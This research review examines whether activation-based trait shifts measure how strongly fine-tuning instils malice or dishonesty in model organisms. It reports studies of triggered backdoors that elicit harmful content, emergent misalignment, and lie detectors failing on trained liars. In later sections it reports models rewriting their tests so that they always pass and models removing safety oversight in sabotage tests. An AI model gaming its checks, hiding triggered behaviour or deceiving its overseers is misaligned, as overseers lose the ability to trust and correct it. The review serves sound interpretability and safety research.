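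Screening can catch such failures before they produce misleading measurements. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a search across 240 traits that kept a trait only if enough of its pairs of opposing prompts produced trait expression scores at least 50 points apart. *Neural Transparency* used a looser filter that kept responses scoring above 50 under the prompt for the trait and below 50 under the opposite prompt, so scores of 51 and 49 would both have passed. A strict filter gives more trustworthy directions but leaves some traits without one.

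Zeng and colleagues took their "evil" direction from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b, using two sets of answers whose mean evil scores differed by about 52 points. The vector worked best at layer 14 of the original model, but the model still refused some requests. In those cases, its written reasoning began to move towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy. Activations can therefore lie far along the evil direction while the final answer is harmless. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from evil in particular. A trait shift measured along this vector would also depend on how the variant represents evil, which its own fine-tuning may have changed.

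Even two good directions can interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits, both at full strength. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. Perhaps two full-strength vectors pushed the activations too far. But fine-tuning can also move a model along several trait directions at once, so a large shift along one doesn't guarantee that the trait will show.

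### The direction depends on the character

Researchers normally extract a trait's direction while the model is playing its default role of helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracts trait vectors using prompts that give the model other personas. The model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Vectors that differed more also steered the model differently and varied in how well they worked as probes, which detect a trait from activations. According to the paper, probes and steering vectors may work less well the further a model moves from the standard assistant persona.

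Model organisms are often trained to stop acting like the standard assistant. If trained characters behave like prompted ones in this respect, a direction taken from the starting model will fit a strongly trained organism worse than a weakly trained one. The trait shift could then understate the trait most in the organisms that have most of it, making differences among them look smaller than they are. One check is to extract the direction again from the fine-tuned model and report its cosine similarity with the original. A low value would suggest that the shift no longer measures quite the same thing, but it wouldn't show how to correct the measurement.

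In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a single preference direction that kept tracking the model's choices even when different prompts and situations changed what it preferred. A preference differs from a trait like malice, but the result suggests that some directions keep their meaning when the persona changes, so each trait is worth checking separately.

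Nadaf's experiments give a rough idea of how much a direction from the starting model might miss. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned organism as it generated answers eliminated 36% of its misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace made almost no difference. The trained behaviour may also depend on other parts of the activation space, in which case a projection onto the original subspace captures only part of what training did. Alternatively, removing the subspace this late may be a weaker intervention.

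### Is the projection graded or just on and off?

A direction could separate malicious answers from harmless ones perfectly and still be useless for grading how malicious an answer is, if it gave one reading for all malicious text and another for everything else. *Neural Transparency* tests for this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with eight traits. For each trait, another model, Claude Haiku, wrote 25 system prompts, five for each level of the trait from 1 to 5. The researchers projected the activations at the last token of each prompt onto the trait direction, then fitted a straight line relating the projection to the level.

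R² is the share of the variation in projections that the line explains. It was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The researchers suggest that hallucination is harder to elicit consistently, and that refusals may have left fewer examples for the safety-related traits.

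A projection can have a high R² even if it takes only two values. For example, one that is low for levels 1 and 2 and high for levels 3 to 5 would have an R² of 0.75, the most that any two-valued score can reach when the five levels are equally common. The highest R² among the eight traits is 0.90, so that trait's projection must be graded to some extent. The R² values for sycophancy and encouragement could come from either a graded but noisy projection or a two-valued one.

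The test was also somewhat lenient, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest average R² and reported the fit on the same prompts. The levels were instructions to Claude Haiku, not measurements of how the chatbot then behaved, so the results show that the projection can follow the strength of a description, but not that it follows the strength of a trait.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Nadaf added the leading direction of the misalignment subspace to the activations of the original model, before any fine-tuning, at three layers. Over five increasing doses, the misalignment rate was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any dose. At the highest of these doses, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions,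 by 36 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that moving further along the direction makes misaligned answers more common, but not that each answer becomes gradually worse. The judge's alignment scores took only about ten different values, so Nadaf notes that the rate mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular number. For this reason, Nadaf mainly measured how much more probable the model makes a given misaligned answer than an aligned one of similar length. This measure can rise even when the model never writes a misaligned answer.

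The relationship wasn't linear either, at least when measured in dose steps. The first step added 0.3 percentage points to the misalignment rate and the last added 25.6. If fine-tuning works similarly, two organisms could both have misalignment rates near zero but quite different trait shifts. But Nadaf steered one model along one direction, whereas fine-tuning changes many directions at once and may affect each token differently.

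The relationship between the shift and the trait can also fail when the shift is very large. At doses above Nadaf's main range, the measured misalignment rate fell because fewer answers were coherent, although 87% of the coherent answers at the next dose were misaligned. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) steered a model towards a concise persona at strengths from 0.1 to 1.5. As the strength rose, a rank-based measure of how closely the final layer matched the target improved from 1,684 to 274 (lower is better), while the average answer shrank from 209 characters to 42. Shorter answers were partly the aim, but above a strength of about 1.0 the model began to produce fragments or nothing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also describes steering strength as a trade-off between showing the trait and writing well. A very large trait shift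 may therefore mean that training damaged the model, so reports of one should include a coherence score.

### An alternative score based on interpolation

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, convert projections into the units of a behavioural score. They run the model with three kinds of prompt: one that promotes a trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. A judge scores the answers to the first two from 0 to 100, which gives a high anchor $s_+$ and a low anchor $s_-$. The activations show where the neutral answers lie between them. Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the average activation under the discouraging prompt, $\mathbf{h}$ the average under the neutral prompt, and $\mathbf{v}$ the vector from $\mathbf{b}$ to the average under the promoting prompt. Then

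$$c = \frac{(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \text{score} = s_- + c\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

If the anchors are 10 and 90 and the neutral activations lie a tenth of the way along, $c$ is 0.1 and the score is 18. Ma and colleagues used this method to score ordinary models on the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology, not to measure fine-tuning, but it is easy to extend. If the anchors and $\mathbf{v}$ stay fixed, fine-tuning changes $c$ by the raw trait shift divided by the length of $\mathbf{v}$. With a length of 5, Model A's shift of 2.0 would raise $c$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and its score from 18 to 50. Model B's shift of 3.0 would raise its score to 66. These scores are easier to interpret than raw units because they compare the effect of training with the effect of asking for the trait in a prompt.

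The method's main advantage is stability. Ma and colleagues scored each model with ten sets of questions that differed in wording or content. For extraversion in Qwen-2.5-7B, the new score's standard deviation across the sets was 2.5 points, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two self-report personality questionnaires and 15.3 when a judge scored the model's free answers directly. The new score varied least for every trait in the results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, though sometimes only slightly.

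A stable score can still be wrong. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, the interpolated score was 32, while the judge's direct score was 12. The method assumes that behaviour changes at a constant rate between the two anchors. If behaviour instead changes little at first and steeply later, as in Nadaf's experiment, a model could be a third of the way between the anchors and show almost none of the trait, so the interpolated score would be too high. This may not explain the neuroticism gap, and Ma and colleagues point out that the neutral activations may not lie near the line between the anchors.

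Two further features make the score less suitable for model organisms. Ma and colleagues limit $c$ to the range from 0 to 1, so an organism that has gone beyond what the prompt could elicit gets the same score as one that only matches it. It would be better to drop this limit when grading organisms. The score also uses the same kind of direction as the ordinary trait shift, so drift that has no effect on the output can still distort the score.

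## Does a larger shift go with more malicious behaviour?

A larger shift generally goes with more malicious behaviour. Answers that lie further along the evil direction tend to be more malicious, and malicious training data move a model further along it than data that are merely wrong. But most of the evidence comes from comparing answers within one model or comparing only two models, so it is less clear whether the shift can rank a larger set of model organisms. The measure also misses malice that appears only under certain conditions, unless the test prompts meet those conditions.

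### Evil advice and wrong advice

Su and colleagues wanted to know whether emergent misalignment comes from learning false content or from learning a character. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on everyday questions with either evil answers from GPT-5 or incorrect advice from OpenAI. The incorrect advice can be dangerous to follow but expresses no wish to hurt the user.

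In both models, training on the evil answers led to much higher evil trait expression and misalignment scores than training on the incorrect advice, which left both scores close to zero. Su and colleagues plot these scores but don't give exact figures. The evil character also appeared in answers on subjects outside the training data, although its scores were well below those of the sycophantic and hallucinating models on their own traits.

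On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models trained on evil answers did about as well as the originals, so their malice doesn't seem to be a side effect of damage to the models. The models trained on incorrect advice did worse on the test.

### Two results about projections

Su and colleagues' projection analysis is narrower than their behavioural tests. It covers only Qwen2.5-14B models fine-tuned on health questions, so it provides no evidence about Llama.

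Su and colleagues compared the trait shift from training on the evil data with the shift from training on the incorrect advice, measuring both along the evil direction over response tokens. The evil data produced a much larger shift, and the model trained on it also expressed the trait more strongly.

Su and colleagues describe this as a pattern across individual instances, but as a comparison between models it covers only two. A measure unrelated to malice would have a 1 in 2 chance of ranking two models correctly, compared with 1 in 120 for five models.

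It was also an easy test to pass. Su and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write data showing malicious intent, harm and suffering. Their judge checked for much the same things, and the evil direction itself comes from prompts that ask for an evil assistant. Training on such data should therefore move a model along that direction. Models that turn malicious after training on insecure code are a harder test, and the result for them depends on the training method, as a later section explains.

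For the other result, Su and colleagues compared responses from a single model, which they had trained to be evil only when a trigger phrase was present. They projected the activations for its responses onto the evil direction and found that larger projections consistently went with higher trait expression scores. They give no correlation coefficient for this result or for the one about training data.

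Even a high coefficient would be hard to interpret here, because the responses fall into two groups, with and without the trigger. Suppose the groups are equally large and their averages differ by 6 units of projection and 60 points of evil score. Within each group, the projections have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the two are unrelated. The correlation over all the responses is then

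$$r = \frac{3 \times 30}{\sqrt{(3^2 + 1^2)(30^2 + 10^2)}} = \frac{90}{100} = 0.9$$

The 3 and 30 are the distances from each group's average to the overall average. A correlation of 0.9 could therefore arise just because the projection differs between responses with and without the trigger. To find out whether the projection also varies with how malicious a response is, a researcher would have to calculate the correlation among the triggered responses alone.

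### Ranking responses is not ranking models

Suppose the projection does grade malice among the responses of every model. It could still put the models themselves in the wrong order. Imagine two organisms fine-tuned from the same starting model, each giving three answers:

| | Projections | Evil scores | Average projection | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1, 2, 3 | 30, 50, 70 | 2 | 50 |
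| Model D | 4, 5, 6 | 10, 30, 50 | 5 | 30 |

Within each model, one more unit of projection goes with 20 more points of evil score. But Model D has a larger average projection than the other model and a lower average score. At the same evil score, Model D's projection is higher, perhaps because its training data changed how it represents a subject such as medicine. Subtracting the starting model's average projection doesn't remove this difference, because the same number is subtracted for both models.

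Su and colleagues measured activations on the model's own responses, so their within-model result may mainly show that the evil direction can detect malicious text. Running the same responses through the starting model would test this.

To test directly whether the shift ranks models by how maliciously they behave, a researcher would train perhaps twenty model organisms to different strengths, measure each one's shift on neutral prompts, and correlate the shifts with behaviour on separate questions. The organisms should differ in their training data as well as in the amount of training. Otherwise, any measure that grows with training would appear to predict behaviour.

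### Traits that appear only after a trigger

Su and colleagues' triggered models, described earlier, showed a trait only when a phrase such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO" came before the question. For all three characters in both Llama and Qwen, the phrase brought out the intended trait while scores for the others stayed low. Projections onto the evil direction, measured only in Qwen, also stayed near their baseline without the trigger.

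Ordinary prompts therefore give a low reading for a model that can be very harmful. When Su and colleagues gave the evil versions malicious requests without the trigger, Llama refused 95% and Qwen 97%. They then combined the trigger with a prompt that suited the evil character, and Llama produced usable harmful content in 89% of cases and Qwen in 95%.

The reading can depend on the prompt even without a planted trigger. Su and colleagues also tested the Qwen model they had trained on evil answers throughout. Its projections stayed near the baseline when it refused direct malicious requests, but were much higher when a prompt suited to the character got it to comply. Much of that gap may come from the text of the responses, since the comparison is between refusals and harmful answers.

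Triggers can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, less than 0.4% of the models' answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers used a system prompt to request answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

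They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Inoculation prompting, a method for preventing misalignment, can also create a trigger for it. The method puts an instruction asking for the bad behaviour before every training example, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, one model per set, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The five models' average misalignment rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction restored.

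### Average or triggered strength?

Because of these cases, we have to decide whether "how strongly instilled" means how much the trait shows on average or how much it shows under the conditions that bring it out.

The average describes what ordinary users will meet, and it can be measured without knowing the trigger. But the average depends on what fraction of the test prompts contain the trigger, which the researcher chooses. Suppose a model's trait shift is 0.1 without the trigger and 3.5 with it. The average shift for that same model is 0.13 if one prompt in a hundred contains the trigger, and 1.8 if half of them do.

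For a model organism, the triggered value seems closer to what the question asks. Someone who trains a model to be evil after a code word has instilled the trait, however rarely anyone uses the word. The obvious objection is that a strong enough prompt can draw malicious answers from models that nobody trained to be malicious. The answer is to give the starting model the same prompt and subtract. If $s_1(c)$ and $s_0(c)$ are the average projections of the fine-tuned and starting models on prompts that contain the cue $c$, then

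$$\text{trait shift under cue } c = s_1(c) - s_0(c)$$

This removes the cue's own effect, which matters for a trigger like "persona: evil". Su and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for behaviour. Given prompts suited to the evil character, the original Llama produced harmful content in 1% of cases and the original Qwen in none. After training on evil answers, the figures were 76% and 81%, so nearly all of the effect came from training.

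A researcher could report the shift on neutral prompts alongside the shift under the strongest known trigger. A model with shifts of 0.1 and 3.5 is very different from one with 1.8 and 1.8, but both would average 1.8 on a test set where half the prompts contain the trigger. The shift under the trigger is easy to measure if the researcher built the trigger, but if it arose by accident, someone has to find it first.

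Activations can help find prompts that bring out misalignment. Kwon and colleagues averaged the activations over the inoculated training examples, at the last token before the answer. They then measured how similar the model's activations were to this average under various system prompts. Prompts with higher similarity tended to bring out more misalignment. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 for Qwen2.5-14B. Similarity between the wording of each prompt and the training instruction was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

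Kwon and colleagues calculated these correlations within each fine-tuned model and then averaged them, so the results show that activations can rank prompts for a given model, not that they can rank models. The researchers recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the text of the answers can't explain the result. But their measure is similarity to the training examples rather than movement along a trait direction, and an auditor would need the training data to calculate it.

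*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that ranks groups of prompts by differences in activations. In all eight backdoored models tested, the group with the trigger scored at least 6.98 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts. One model's trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession also stood out, as did prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise. An auditor might therefore notice a trigger without guessing it exactly.

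### OpenAI's toxic-persona feature

The best evidence comparing many models comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the OpenAI work described earlier. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a learned feature instead of a contrastive direction.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They averaged each feature's activation over 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average rose most. They then steered GPT-4o with each feature to see which caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the toxic-persona feature.

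A feature's activation differs from a projection onto a trait direction. Every activation vector has a projection, positive or negative, but this autoencoder keeps only 64 features active on each token and sets the rest to zero, so a small movement towards the toxic persona may not register. However, nobody has to describe the trait in advance, because the autoencoder learns the feature from patterns in ordinary text.

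Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in nine domains, from law to car maintenance. The models trained on incorrect answers were all misaligned, and the feature's activation increased more in each of them than in any of the aligned models trained on correct answers. The feature's average activation on a single test prompt was enough to classify models accurately, although prompts meant to elicit misalignment worked better than everyday instructions.

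Some of this success was to be expected, because Wang and colleagues chose the feature partly by ranking features on their increase in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly incorrect advice are a fairer test, since they weren't used in that ranking, and the feature separated them too. But perfect separation only requires a threshold between the aligned and misaligned models. All the aligned models had misalignment scores of exactly zero, so separating them from the misaligned models doesn't show that the feature can rank the misaligned ones by their scores.

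In a better test of this question, Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment became noticeable when a quarter of the data was incorrect and reached 61.5% when all of it was. With insecure code, misalignment became noticeable at about three quarters, and its maximum was 17.7%. Activation of the toxic-persona feature also rose with the share of incorrect data in both domains. This is evidence that models with a larger internal shift misbehave more, though all the models came from GPT-4o and Wang and colleagues report no correlation coefficient.

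The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still about zero. The rise may reflect a weak general tendency that the test questions missed. But models trained on these mixtures also began to write insecure code before they showed broader misalignment, so the rise could instead reflect that narrower behaviour.

### When the feature and the behavioural score disagree

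Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats its automatic tests, for example by skipping them. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The higher activity matched worse behaviour in scenarios that the main test didn't include. When a model could remove safety oversight to do better at its task, the model trained to cheat had a sabotage score of 45.7%, against 22.9% for the honest model.

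The opposite happened when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on several human-written datasets, including harmless ones. It gave some answers that the judge classed as misaligned, yet the feature was not very active. The fine-tuned models were also often incoherent, and once Wang and colleagues excluded the most incoherent ones, misalignment was below 1%. They think the judge was mostly counting garbled, provocative text as malice. If so, the feature's low activity was a more accurate measure of malice than the judge's score.

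The feature's activity also didn't match the model's misalignment after an attempt to repair the model trained on insecure code. Further fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced misalignment from 17.7% to 0.5% in 35 training steps. The feature became less active but didn't return to its original level.

The remaining activity might have no effect on behaviour, or it might reflect a trait that appears only with the right prompt. Dubiński and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from insecure-code models repaired with 10,000 harmless conversations when the prompts contained cues related to code. Nobody seems to have checked whether the feature's remaining activation predicts which repaired models will give such answers. That would be a good test of whether the internal measure adds anything to the behavioural one.

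### A large shift is not always an important one

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that move most during training are the ones that cause the new behaviour. They used four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and compared each misaligned model with a control trained on harmless answers in the same domain, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. The misaligned models had misalignment rates between 17% and 35%, and no control exceeded 0.5%.

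Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link, such as sarcasm or manipulation, and used them to steer the control models. Only a fifth of the selected features caused emergent misalignment, and the size of a feature's shift didn't correlate with its effect.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain how this can happen. A feature's contribution to an answer depends on how active it is and also on how sensitive the answer is to it. They estimate the contribution at each token as

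$$\text{contribution} \approx -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\big((\mathbf{a}-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ gives the rate at which the answer becomes less probable as each number in the activation increases. The second factor resembles a trait shift, but if the first is near zero, even a large shift contributes almost nothing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose 100 features by contribution and 100 by change in activation. More of those chosen by contribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment.

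Researchers can still compare two organisms along the same direction, as long as the organisms' answers are about equally sensitive to it. But they can't tell from a shift of 3 along one trait direction and 2 along another which trait training instilled more strongly.

A single malicious direction may also capture only part of what changed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activation fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Two model organisms could have the same increase in the toxic-persona feature but behave differently because the helpful-assistant features fell further in one of them. The contrastive evil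 direction runs from helpful answers to evil ones, so a shift along it may reflect both changes, but it combines them into one number.

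## Does the shift grade dishonesty and deception?

Dishonesty is harder to grade than malice because it depends on what the speaker believes as well as on the words. A model that says Britain voted to stay in the European Union may be lying, or training may have changed what it believes. When researchers fine-tune a model on wrong answers, its activations shift further along a dishonesty direction the more wrong the answers are. But the shift may measure only how false the answers are, not how dishonest the model has become.

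### Falsehood, lying and deception

A direction labelled "dishonesty" or "deception" could represent falsehood, lying or deception. A falsehood is an untrue statement. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Deception requires an aim to mislead, but not a false statement. For example, a company can deceive investors by leaving a lawsuit out of an otherwise accurate report.

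Researchers usually infer what a model "believes" from the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to answer differently. They may also use a truth probe, a classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

The prompts for extracting a direction often mix these meanings. In *ORBIT* (2026), the prompt for deception asks for answers that mislead, leave out key facts or are false. The resulting direction has a cosine of 0.76 with a separate direction for dishonesty, so the two overlap heavily. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a deception axis based on characters such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, who mislead mainly by omission. A model trained to state falsehoods may therefore not move far along that axis. Shifts in honesty, one of the seven traits that Nghiem and colleagues monitor, need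 the same careful interpretation.

A direction extracted with opposing system prompts may also partly represent being told to lie, whether or not the model does so. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compares models told to be honest with models told to lie about simple statements, such as what a group of lions is called. Sometimes a model told to lie failed to do so, but its activations along the direction from honesty to lying still resembled those for successful lies.

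### Training on increasingly wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how wrong the training data were in four domains: school mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. They had the model write wrong answers and then rewrite each one three times to make it worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. One model's answers about where to see the Eiffel Tower ranged from Madrid at the lowest level to floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

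The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level in each domain and trained control copies on correct answers. They repeated the behavioural tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B. The less the starting model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. Within each domain, this correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on the other.

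Trait shifts were measured by projecting each Qwen3.6-27B model's answers to 50 neutral questions onto eight directions: dishonesty, overconfidence, machiavellianism (a scheming, manipulative attitude to others), hallucination, manipulativeness, sycophancy, evil and callousness. The shifts along dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism were the largest, and they grew as the training data became more wrong. A confident writing style can't fully explain this, because the answers at every level of wrongness followed the same instruction not to hedge.

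The paper shows the sizes of these shifts only in plots, but it gives numbers for the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran all 20 datasets through the original Qwen2.5-7B and projected the activations onto directions for the same eight traits. Within each domain, the rank correlation between the dishonesty projection and the level of wrongness was between 0.70 and 1.00, with a median of 0.80. The overconfidence projection rose with each level of wrongness in all four domains. A random ordering of five levels would reach a correlation of at least 0.80 about 7% of the time, so the agreement between domains is more convincing than any single correlation.

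Comparisons across domains were much less reliable. When the researchers pooled all 20 datasets, the correlation between the projections and the misalignment each dataset caused was 0.78 for machiavellianism, 0.55 for overconfidence and only 0.05 for dishonesty. The domains had different baselines. For example, even the most inaccurate answers about sports had a below-average dishonesty projection. This problem may affect trait shifts less, because every fine-tuned model answers the same neutral questions.

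### Same falsehood, different belief

In these experiments, the more wrong an answer was, the less believable it was to the starting model and the more misalignment it caused. The growth in the dishonesty shift could therefore track any of the three. To separate them, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept the false fact the same and changed how they taught it.

The researchers chose 12 facts that the starting model clearly represented as true, and generated two datasets of answers based on a false version of each. For the first dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, for instance by claiming that Remain won the Brexit referendum, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. For the second, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed both prompts before fine-tuning.

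All the fine-tuned models stated the false fact, but those trained on the coherent story generally believed it more. They were also less misaligned for all 12 facts on one set of test questions, and for 11 on the other. A measure of falsehood should be about the same for both kinds of training, whereas a measure of dishonesty should be higher for models that state the fact without believing it.

For seven of the facts, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected both false datasets through the starting model and subtracted the projections for matching datasets with the true fact. Both false datasets projected higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. They conclude that the directions detect falsehood but don't predict how much the data will misalign a model.

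The results for individual facts are slightly less clear. The answers written under the instruction to be incorrect had a higher dishonesty projection for all seven facts, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only four. Sycophancy was the only trait with a clear difference for every fact, possibly because the prompt told the model to assert a claim without qualifying it. Evil and callousness were clearly higher in the other dataset for three facts each, even though that dataset caused less misalignment.

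However, this tested the training data, not the trait shift. The starting model disbelieves the false fact in both datasets, and the difference in belief develops during training, so we would expect the starting model's readings on the two datasets to be similar even if the direction tracked lying. A direct test would measure the fine-tuned models on neutral questions and check whether the models that still represent the truth have larger dishonesty shifts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report no such comparison, so we don't yet know whether the shift grades a disposition to be dishonest.

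The study also provides little evidence about deception in the full sense. Its prompts ask the model for wrong answers and, in one case, ask it not to mention the error, but they give it no reason to mislead anyone. Its behavioural tests count all misaligned answers together, with no separate score for lying or deceiving.

| Meaning | What it requires | How the study tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | An untrue statement | Rates how wrong the answers are |
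| Lying | An untrue statement that the model disbelieves | Compares the model's answers with a truth probe and its multiple-choice probabilities |
| Deception | An aim to mislead | No direct test |

Training a model to contradict what it knows doesn't always make it broadly dishonest, either. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on its own reasoning about whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Training on right and wrong conclusions usually had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests. They then selected 34 persuasive wrong answers, and a probe recovered the blogger's actual gender in 74% of cases. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more dishonest about Chinese censorship but didn't increase lying under pressure in another test. This training was much weaker than in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues'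 wrongness experiments, which used 1,672 questions per level, and the model probably believes a guess about a blogger less firmly than a well-known fact.

### When the direction follows the wording

A dishonesty direction can also respond to how a lie is phrased. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that earlier tests showed it knew. They built one direction from characters who deny knowledge they have and characters who are honest about what they know. In Llama-3.3-70B, this direction flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

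The researchers then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." They scored each direction by the probability that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance. Their three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72. These scores are weak evidence that the directions detect lies, because the lies and honest replies answered different questions and 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. On Mistral, one of the three directions scored above the equivalent threshold.

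The model's activations did differ somewhat depending on whether it knew the answer. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, with the same denial following every question. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral. It barely beat the random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

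Persona directions do better on some other lies. One that combined several kinds of deceptive character averaged 0.899 over five datasets on Llama, though only 0.441 on Qwen. But in a model organism trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it, every persona direction taken from the starting Llama was near chance at separating lies from honest denials.

A direction learned from fine-tuned models can depend on wording too. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible but incorrect answers. Probes separated the two versions' activations almost perfectly on the original questions, but scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" because the experiment doesn't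 test whether the models still know the correct answers.

The same uncertainty applies to many model organisms. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to say it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions rather than its beliefs, and may teach only simple deception.

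Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state the truth in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Three lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. On the trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. These detectors classify individual answers rather than measure a shift, but the drop suggests that directions derived from prompted lies may be unreliable for grading trained ones.

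### Other measurements before and after training

At least two other studies measured related directions before and after fine-tuning and also tested behaviour. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a truth probe scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

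| Training | Change in score for false statements | Rate of defending claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a historical character's answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

Models trained on a character's answers, such as Darwin's, readily spoke in character but still represented the character's outdated beliefs as false. The misaligned model came to represent claims such as denials of historical atrocities as noticeably closer to true. A larger shift in how true a model represented claims to be didn't always mean that it defended them more often, although the two kinds of model were tested on different claims. A truth probe also measures belief rather than dishonesty, and a model that training has led to believe a falsehood is lying less when it repeats it.

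Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked a deception direction during reinforcement learning. They gave two small models coding problems and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. Both models eventually learned to replace the tests with code that always passed. Before training, the researchers had used pairs of ordinary sentences to extract directions for deception, taking shortcuts and awareness of being evaluated. When they extracted the directions again after training, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, so changes in the directions can't explain the results.

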